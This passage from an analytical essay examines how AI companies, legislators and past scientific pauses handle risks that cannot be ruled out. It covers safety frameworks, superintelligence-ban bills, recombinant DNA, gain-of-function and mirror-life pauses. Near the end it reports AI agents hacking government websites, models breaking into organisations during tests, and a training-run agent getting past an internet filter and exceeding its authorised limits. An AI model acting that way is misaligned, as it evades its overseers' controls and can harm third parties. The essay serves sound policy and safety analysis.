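Many people in the industry gain from the opposite message. The Hindustan Times reports that 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned against regulation that would "drive innovation overseas". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers need, has agreed with President Trump that there is too much alarm about AI. The fact that people gain from a conclusion doesn't show that they are lying.

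Even the companies that warn most about AI risk may understate it. Amodei writes of the risks that "we can make them very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe this because only this belief justifies Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to improve the industry's standards. Kokotajlo thinks the companies' talk of caution uses up political will that could have produced something stronger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

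The disqualification rule requires an upper bound, so calling a risk "very small" wouldn't satisfy it. A company under pressure to give a number might produce one like Compton's three in a million, for which Kent could find no calculation.

We have firmer evidence about who controls the tests. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests some frontier models. He told the Los Angeles Times that the companies are promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. There are no universal standards for such tests, so a company that picks its evaluator may in effect pick the standard too.

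### Remedies, and how people could game them

**Independent assessors** would make it harder to publish only the clean batch of results. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. Evaluators with ties to the industry can still expose problems. The evaluation lab Transluce, which has worked with OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites.

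But companies could lobby over how the agencies rate evaluators, or restrict what evaluators see. An evaluator might go easy on a company where she hopes to work. Paying evaluators from a common fund isn't enough either, since six cigarette makers jointly set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Who chooses the questions matters at least as much as who pays.

Mandatory disclosure would make it harder for a developer to hide bad results. Anthropic proposes public risk reports every six months and an unredacted version for evaluators. A developer could respond by hiding important results among thousands of pages, claiming those results are trade secrets, or not running a test that might go badly. Tobacco companies used the first tactic when the British government consulted on plain cigarette packs. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*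 found that two of them submitted a huge volume of evidence but left out the industry's own research on packaging. Regulators could limit such tactics by requiring developers to register their safety tests in advance and report every result.

**A credibility test for claimed threats** would filter out some invented warnings, but AI developers and their opponents could both exploit it. In the same consultation, the tobacco companies judged published studies by "unrealistic and perfectionist criteria". A developer could apply the same criteria to any evidence of danger. Its opponents could publish several papers that all rely on one speculative scenario and present them as independent support.

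**Penalties for withholding evidence** have to be large. If hiding a bad result is worth 50 to a company and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the fine must exceed 250 to make hiding it unprofitable. Anthropic favors fines that grow with a company's global revenue, and protection for whistleblowers, who would raise the chance of getting caught. Companies might still avoid putting their worries in writing.

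Anthropic's proposed ban on false statements covers what developers say about their own compliance and tests, so it wouldn't stop a company from inventing a danger in a rival's system. A regulator could fine people whenever she rejects their warning. In the earlier example, where her staff accept 20% of invented warnings, a fine above 10 would deter the company. But her staff also reject 10% of warnings about real dangers, so an employee who gains nothing by speaking up would risk a fine for telling the truth. It would be better to punish only people who knowingly mislead the regulator.

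Review dates would stop a doubt from blocking a project forever, but both sides could still exploit them. If the prohibition lapses automatically on the review date, the developer can skip safety research and wait. If it continues automatically, a rival can pay another 2 for a fresh doubt before every review. A regulator could make both tactics harder by deciding at the start what evidence would lift the prohibition, and by letting later objections extend it only if they rest on new evidence. However, someone may notice a real danger late without having new evidence for it, and their objection would then not extend the prohibition.

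## What companies and legislators do when a risk cannot be ruled out

AI companies have mostly followed a weaker version of the disqualification rule when they couldn't rule out a danger. If a company can't show that a new model lacks a dangerous capability, it treats the model as though it has that capability and adds safeguards, but still releases it.

### Safeguards instead of a halt

Anthropic acted on a risk it could not rule out when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published rules for managing catastrophic risk, defined AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict protections. A model needed level 3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

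Anthropic had concluded that its earlier models did not cross its threshold for helping people acquire biological weapons, but the evidence on Opus 4 was less clear. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not claim that it had.

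Anthropic released the model with level 3 protections, including automated filters that block requests for help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. It adopted these protections because of doubt about the risk, but the same level of protection became a normal condition of release for the more capable models that followed.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's policy has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. It released the system with added monitoring of conversations and restrictions on users who seemed to be seeking dangerous information. It did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025.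 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI classified as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. According to Reuters, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

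If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker controls for weeks. The Astra case therefore supports acting when a risk cannot be ruled out, but it is weak evidence that companies stop in that situation, since OpenAI released the model after confirming the danger.

This approach can sometimes satisfy the disqualification rule. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model could really help amateurs build a bioweapon, but can't defend that figure. The company can assume the model has that capability. If releasing such a model without safeguards would carry at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, the safeguards have to prevent nine in ten of those catastrophes to bring the risk down to 0.1%. If they prevent only half, the risk could be as high as 0.5%, and the rule forbids the release.

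The company needs good evidence about its safeguards, even though it no longer needs to know whether the model is dangerous. Such evidence is scarce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that none proved its safeguards against misuse were good enough to meet its own thresholds. No company set a proper numerical target for those safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them.

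### How much risk do companies say they accept?

A company has to state a tolerance limit before it can apply one. The review, by researchers at SaferAI, tested whether companies do this. It used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a company scored from 0%, if its policy didn't mention the matter, to 100%, if its policy dealt with it as well as possible. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

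The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

Several companies describe the harm they want to avoid. For misuse, xAI specifies more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But neither company gives a probability, so we don't know whether it would accept a 1% chance of such harm or only one in a billion.

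The gap is widest for the most uncertain risks. xAI has not stated how much risk of loss of control it would tolerate. Google DeepMind says its thresholds for misalignment are exploratory, so it doesn't set criteria for acceptable risk for them. All 12 companies scored 10% or less for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Hardly any mention asking outsiders or the public how much risk is acceptable, although those people would bear most of it.

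These scores rate written policies, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard, and other reviewers might score the same passages differently. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third. None of this affects the most important finding here, that no company states the highest probability it would accept for a specified level of harm. Anyone can check this by reading the policies.

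Without such a limit, a company can also adjust its thresholds as its models improve. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final policy, published the next month, left them out. Outsiders had no fixed standard to hold xAI to, though this doesn't prove that the company removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

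### Promises to pause

The review also scored companies on whether they commit to stopping if they can't meet their own safety requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%, and most of the rest scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards, but didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta's promise applied only to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover a model whose rivals were equally dangerous. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

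Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Under an exception, the company might lower its requirements if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. It had promised since 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, but under the new version it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on publishing its safety plans and regular reports on the risks from its models.

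The new policy makes the objection about less careful rivals part of the decision to pause. Two companies could have identical models and identical gaps in their safeguards, and only the one with a large lead would have to stop. There is a reasonable case for this, because holding back can raise the total risk if a careless rival catches up, as in Gan's model. But each company decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and if several companies are close together, none of them has to pause. Anthropic has still delayed some training since weakening its promise.

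The law could make such promises more binding. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own safety policies. But Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A court would find it hard to rule that a company had violated its policy if the policy says only that the company "may" do something.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the disqualification rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

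A company that signs has to decide in advance how it will judge whether each risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It then assesses the model, applies its criteria with a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they are. Otherwise it has to reduce the risk, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

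The code deals with uncertainty mainly through the safety margin. Suppose a company decides that a model that can solve 50% of the problems in a virology test is too dangerous without further protection. Because testers may miss some of what the model can do, the company might apply a limit of 40% instead. A model that scores 45% would then need more protection, even though nobody has shown that it can reach 50%.

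The code also refers to the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, but it doesn't require a company to stop because an assessment is lacking. The company has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and it may do so in words instead of numbers. It can therefore find a risk acceptable without a credible upper bound on its probability.

Like the disqualification rule, the code makes the company justify going ahead. The company has to explain to the EU's AI Office why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what might change that conclusion. But it also chooses its own criteria, so it can follow a strict procedure and still set a lenient standard. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a committee of the UK House of Commons wants ministers, rather than companies,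 to decide what risks society accepts, and wants a new regulator to be able to pause dangerous training. This would give the UK an official tolerance limit if ministers were willing to write one down.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

The proposals closest to the full rule would ban superintelligence before anyone knows how to build it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

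On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill and has published a draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the version Sobel introduced.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also proposes a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

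| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | development of superintelligence | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in" |
| ControlAI's draft UK bill | development, deployment and operation of superintelligence | no condition |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | development and deployment of superintelligence | no condition: the ban is permanent |
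| Sanders and Casar, pause | advanced AI development | a regulator that is "up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes" |

None of these conditions is a credible upper bound on risk. The statement comes closest, because scientists would presumably want good evidence before they reached a consensus. But it gives no tolerance limit, and it requires public support, so a developer with excellent evidence that its system was safe would still have to wait if most people didn't want it. This requirement resembles Häggström's demand for consent. It addresses whether people want to take the remaining risk, which evidence about safety can't settle. A consensus can also be hard to recognise, because a well-funded minority can prolong a controversy for decades, as the tobacco companies did.

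Under the American pause, development can resume once the regulator exists and has rules, even if no one has learned more about the danger. What developers can do then depends on how strict those rules are. A government could end the pause quickly by setting up a weak review process, or prolong it for years by delaying the regulator's appointment.

The US definition of superintelligence is also very broad. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify. A second part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to the catastrophe that worries people.

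### How the UK draft would work

The UK draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't depend on the system's goals, so a developer whose system had this ability would break the law even if it proved that the system was perfectly trustworthy.

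A developer could therefore avoid the ban with an inability argument, which would take its system outside the definition, but not by arguing that the system is trustworthy. The draft is stricter than the disqualification rule, under which either argument could support an upper bound. It also excludes trustworthiness arguments, the only kind that might work for systems too capable to contain.

The draft makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence recklessly as well as intentionally. A developer is reckless if there is a substantial risk that their work could lead to a superintelligence and they take that risk less seriously than a reasonable person would. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved any of four "precursor" skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A developer whose model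 had become much better at hacking, as OpenAI's models have, would start with this presumption against them.

People convicted of these crimes could go to prison for life, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Someone who intentionally works on superintelligence could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. In this respect, ControlAI takes the same view of lost benefits as the disqualification rule. Miotti, the group's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that other AI development could continue, which would preserve some of the benefits. But the limits on precursor skills might make this difficult, because skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

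The draft also puts some of the burden of proof on the government. Before prescribing precautions for developers, a minister would have to publish a "precautionary assessment" explaining how ordinary AI work might improve the precursor skills, why the precautions should provide reasonable assurance against this, and why they restrict no more than they need to. The minister would have to review the assessment at least every six months. Emergency orders to stop particular work would last no more than six months unless the minister renewed them and gave Parliament reasons.

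The draft requires regular reviews of the lesser restrictions but contains no procedure for lifting the main ban. Parliament could repeal the ban, but nobody would know beforehand what evidence should persuade it, and a developer would have little reason to produce any.

### What has happened to the bills

Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government refused, saying the bill wasn't the right approach. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, it was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that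 bills of this kind very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

The government had become much more worried by the end of November. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office proposed an international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good purposes. The agreement doesn't include a ban.

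The American proposal is at an earlier stage. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes the bill as "forthcoming" in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Pinsent Masons considers the bill unlikely to get far because the Republican majority in Congress and the Trump administration favour faster AI development.

### A high risk, or one that nobody has shown to be low?

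People want to ban superintelligence for different reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, thinks the risk is extremely high. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so their case for a ban doesn't depend on the disqualification rule.

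Miotti also emphasises how great the danger is, saying that merely slowing down would do "nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This makes sense if superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal whenever somebody built it, but less sense if we don't know how dangerous it would be, because a delay could give researchers time to find out.

The other reason is that nobody has shown the risk to be low. The October 2025 statement fits this view, since it allows that scientists may one day agree superintelligence is safe. Someone could sign it while thinking the chance of catastrophe was only 1%, or while refusing to give a number.

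Sobel has used both arguments. He told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", which is a claim about what we know. In an article for PoliticsHome, he went further and wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". To defend that prediction, he needs positive evidence that control will fail.

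The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, made a claim of the first kind in a letter to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Under the disqualification rule, this lack of evidence would be enough to forbid building such systems if the threat is credible. The government instead concluded that it should seek new standards and more independent testing. A year earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2025) had acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and pointed to the institute's work on building an evidence base. The government accepts much of what supporters of a ban say about the evidence, but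 it does not accept that the burden of proof should fall entirely on developers.

Doubts about forecasting also affect the two arguments differently. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI, MIRI loses much of its support for claiming that the probability is high. Someone who objects that the risk hasn't been shown to be low can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor completely. But if a developer produced a credible upper bound on the risk that was below the limit, the objector should let the developer go ahead, while MIRI would probably look for the mistake in the developer's argument.

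## When scientists and AI developers have stopped work

Neither the British nor the American proposal to ban superintelligence has become law, but scientists have stopped other kinds of work because of dangers they couldn't measure. Those pauses covered narrow classes of experiments and ended when people agreed on rules for the work, not when someone showed that the risk was low.

### Recombinant DNA

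In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. They usually copied the new molecules by putting them into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. A gene for a toxin, or one from a cancer virus, might therefore spread from a laboratory to the public.

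In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for careful thought. They had little data on the hazards and admitted to relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also accepted that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

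The pause would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Under the second condition, work could resume even if nobody knew how harmful the molecules were. As a plan for ending the pause, the signatories also asked for a programme of experiments on the hazards and an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists objected to the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Scientists had a financial reason to comply as well as a moral one, since the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the research and could withhold money.

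In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
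|---|---|---|
| Minimal | joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | laboratory coats; no eating or smoking |
| Low | joining DNA from harmless bacteria that don't normally swap genes | no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | copying random pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria | gloves, low air pressure in the laboratory, and bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
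| High | making a very dangerous human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The participants assigned these levels without knowing the probability of harm. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start. They called the assignments interim and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more.

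Weakened bacteria made this approach more reasonable. If tests show that a new strain is a million times less likely than ordinary *E. coli* to survive outside the laboratory, the chance that it spreads to the public falls by roughly the same factor, even if nobody knows how harmful it would be. The participants thought that special strains could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", but they also let researchers begin low-risk experiments with existing strains and switch to safer ones later. If the threat was credible, the disqualification rule would have made even those experiments wait for a credible upper bound on the risk of catastrophe.

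The Los Angeles Times' *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle* explained in August 1976 that NIH had turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines, which replaced the voluntary moratorium. Some people outside science were not satisfied. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that something "could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". According to Time's *Doomsday*, Harvard and MIT stopped some of their work while an eight-member citizens' board studied it. The city then let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

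Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer reported that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Regulators had relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. By then most of the experiments were unregulated, and some had become high-school exercises. Berg and Singer concluded that the people who thought there was no risk were right, but said those people had relied on intuition and expertise because there were few data in 1975. The pause looks unnecessary in hindsight, but that doesn't mean it was unreasonable given how little data scientists had at the time.

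Critics of Asilomar are more troubled by who made the decision. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues argue that molecular biologists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best, mainly accidental escape from a laboratory. The biologists left biosecurity and ethics off the agenda and didn't consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. No one from the developing world attended. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

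Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethics deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative. That was a sensible way to get through a three-day meeting. But Jasanoff and her colleagues see the later fight over genetically modified crops as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded. A narrow agenda helped scientists agree quickly on laboratory safety, but it couldn't settle what the public thought of the technology.

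### Two pauses in influenza research

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed up to about 60% of those known to have caught it. In late 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported making versions that could spread between mammals. Critics feared that such a virus might escape and start a pandemic, or that terrorists might copy the method.

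In January 2012, scientists studying H5N1 bird flu agreed to stop transmission experiments for 60 days. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier and Kawaoka promoted the idea together with the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board. The pause was meant to give scientists time to explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures, and governments time to review their policies.

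The pause lasted a year. When 40 scientists ended it in January 2013, they said its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). US-funded work still had to wait for new funding rules. Kawaoka said in WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013) that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger," since similar viruses might arise naturally.

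Nobody had independently assessed whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible". In an editorial, *Nature* also regretted the lack of an assessment, though it thought the year had produced better explanations of the safety measures and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. The condition for ending the pause was part of the problem, because scientists could meet the aim of explaining their work without learning anything new about its dangers.

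The US government, which funded much of the research, imposed the second pause. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People often call such work gain-of-function research. The government allowed exceptions for urgent public health or security needs and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014).

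Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how to estimate the risk. US laboratories at the second-highest level of biosafety had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per year. Various models put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying these figures gives

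0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

so they put the chance of a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each laboratory-year. They then assumed that a pandemic would infect between 24% and 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. In an erratum, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby*, corrected the resulting death toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion.

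A limit of 0.1% per laboratory-year would barely permit this work. If ten laboratories each worked for ten years, the total risk would be between about 1% and 10%, so it matters a great deal whether a limit applies to each laboratory-year or to all the work together. The inputs were also open to dispute. Fouchier estimated the chance of an infection in his own laboratory at one in a million per year, 2,000 times lower than the figure Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that stricter laboratories and vaccinated workers might make their estimate too high, but said that laboratories in other countries might be less safe.

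NIH then paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for a fuller study, which ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study measured how much riskier the modified viruses were than natural ones, as Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. This is useful for choosing between experiments, but it doesn't give the total risk. If a modification makes an accident ten times as dangerous, we still need to know how dangerous the accident was to begin with. The study quantified the risks of theft and attack only in part. Gryphon Scientific said in its *Risk Benefit Analysis of GOF Progress Update* that it would describe the obstacles to achieving the benefits instead of giving probabilities.

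The government had said that the pause would end when officials adopted a new policy, so its end didn't depend on the results. Officials hoped to adopt the policy within a year but took more than three. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause because the health department had issued a framework for reviewing individual proposals before funding them. By then, analysts had quantified part of the risk, but there was no agreed limit to compare it with.

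The pause was also incomplete. Francis Collins, then head of NIH, said the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause ended when the government adopted a review framework. Some of the experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the framework but thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. The framework did not settle the argument about risk, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.

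### Mirror life

Scientists have called for a halt to work on creating mirror life, a dangerous experiment that no one can do yet. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell made of such molecules.

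The immune system might have trouble fighting a mirror bacterium. When ordinary bacteria invade the body, enzymes cut up their proteins and immune cells display the pieces, which helps trigger a wider response. Those enzymes fit natural proteins as a right-hand glove fits a right hand, so they might be unable to cut mirror proteins. The viruses that attack bacteria and many of the microbes that eat them face a similar problem. A mirror bacterium that escaped could therefore multiply in soil or water with few natural enemies, and most existing antibiotics might not work against it.

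A mirror bacterium would need food, and much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and a photosynthetic mirror bacterium could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages on how someone might make them and what the bacteria could do. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and didn't put a probability on the catastrophe. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

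This is closer to the disqualification rule than anything in the DNA or influenza cases. It mainly lacks a tolerance limit, so it isn't clear how much evidence would be compelling. The warning is also more persuasive because some of the people who gave it had something to lose. Adamala, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

The scientists who warned against creating mirror cells didn't want to stop research on mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down. The disagreement is mostly about which steps toward a mirror cell to restrict. A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also make a mirror cell easier to build. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes large mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that worries about hypothetical organisms shouldn't block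 useful work on molecules. Banning only the mirror cell itself preserves more benefits, but leaves fewer technical obstacles for someone who ignores the ban.

Scientists discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, on the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference, and again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Researchers can still collect evidence, for instance by testing how immune cells react to individual mirror proteins. These proteins can't reproduce, so testing them carries little of the danger that mirror cells might pose.

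### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 pauses

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter warned of harms ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control of civilisation, but gave no probability for any of them. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a pause if the companies didn't stop quickly.

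More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, but no leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at that point, but that was already the company's plan. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, a few months later. Most signers had no control over the training runs they wanted to stop, whereas the people who called for a pause on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 included leading practitioners, who could start by stopping their own work.

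AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026 after their systems caused real incidents. The first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company said that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

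OpenAI stopped more work the next month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an AI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

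OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had put additional safeguards in place. That condition depends on the company's confidence, so an outsider can't easily check whether OpenAI has met it. A few days later, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for training runs, which could provide a better test, particularly if people outside the company reviewed it.

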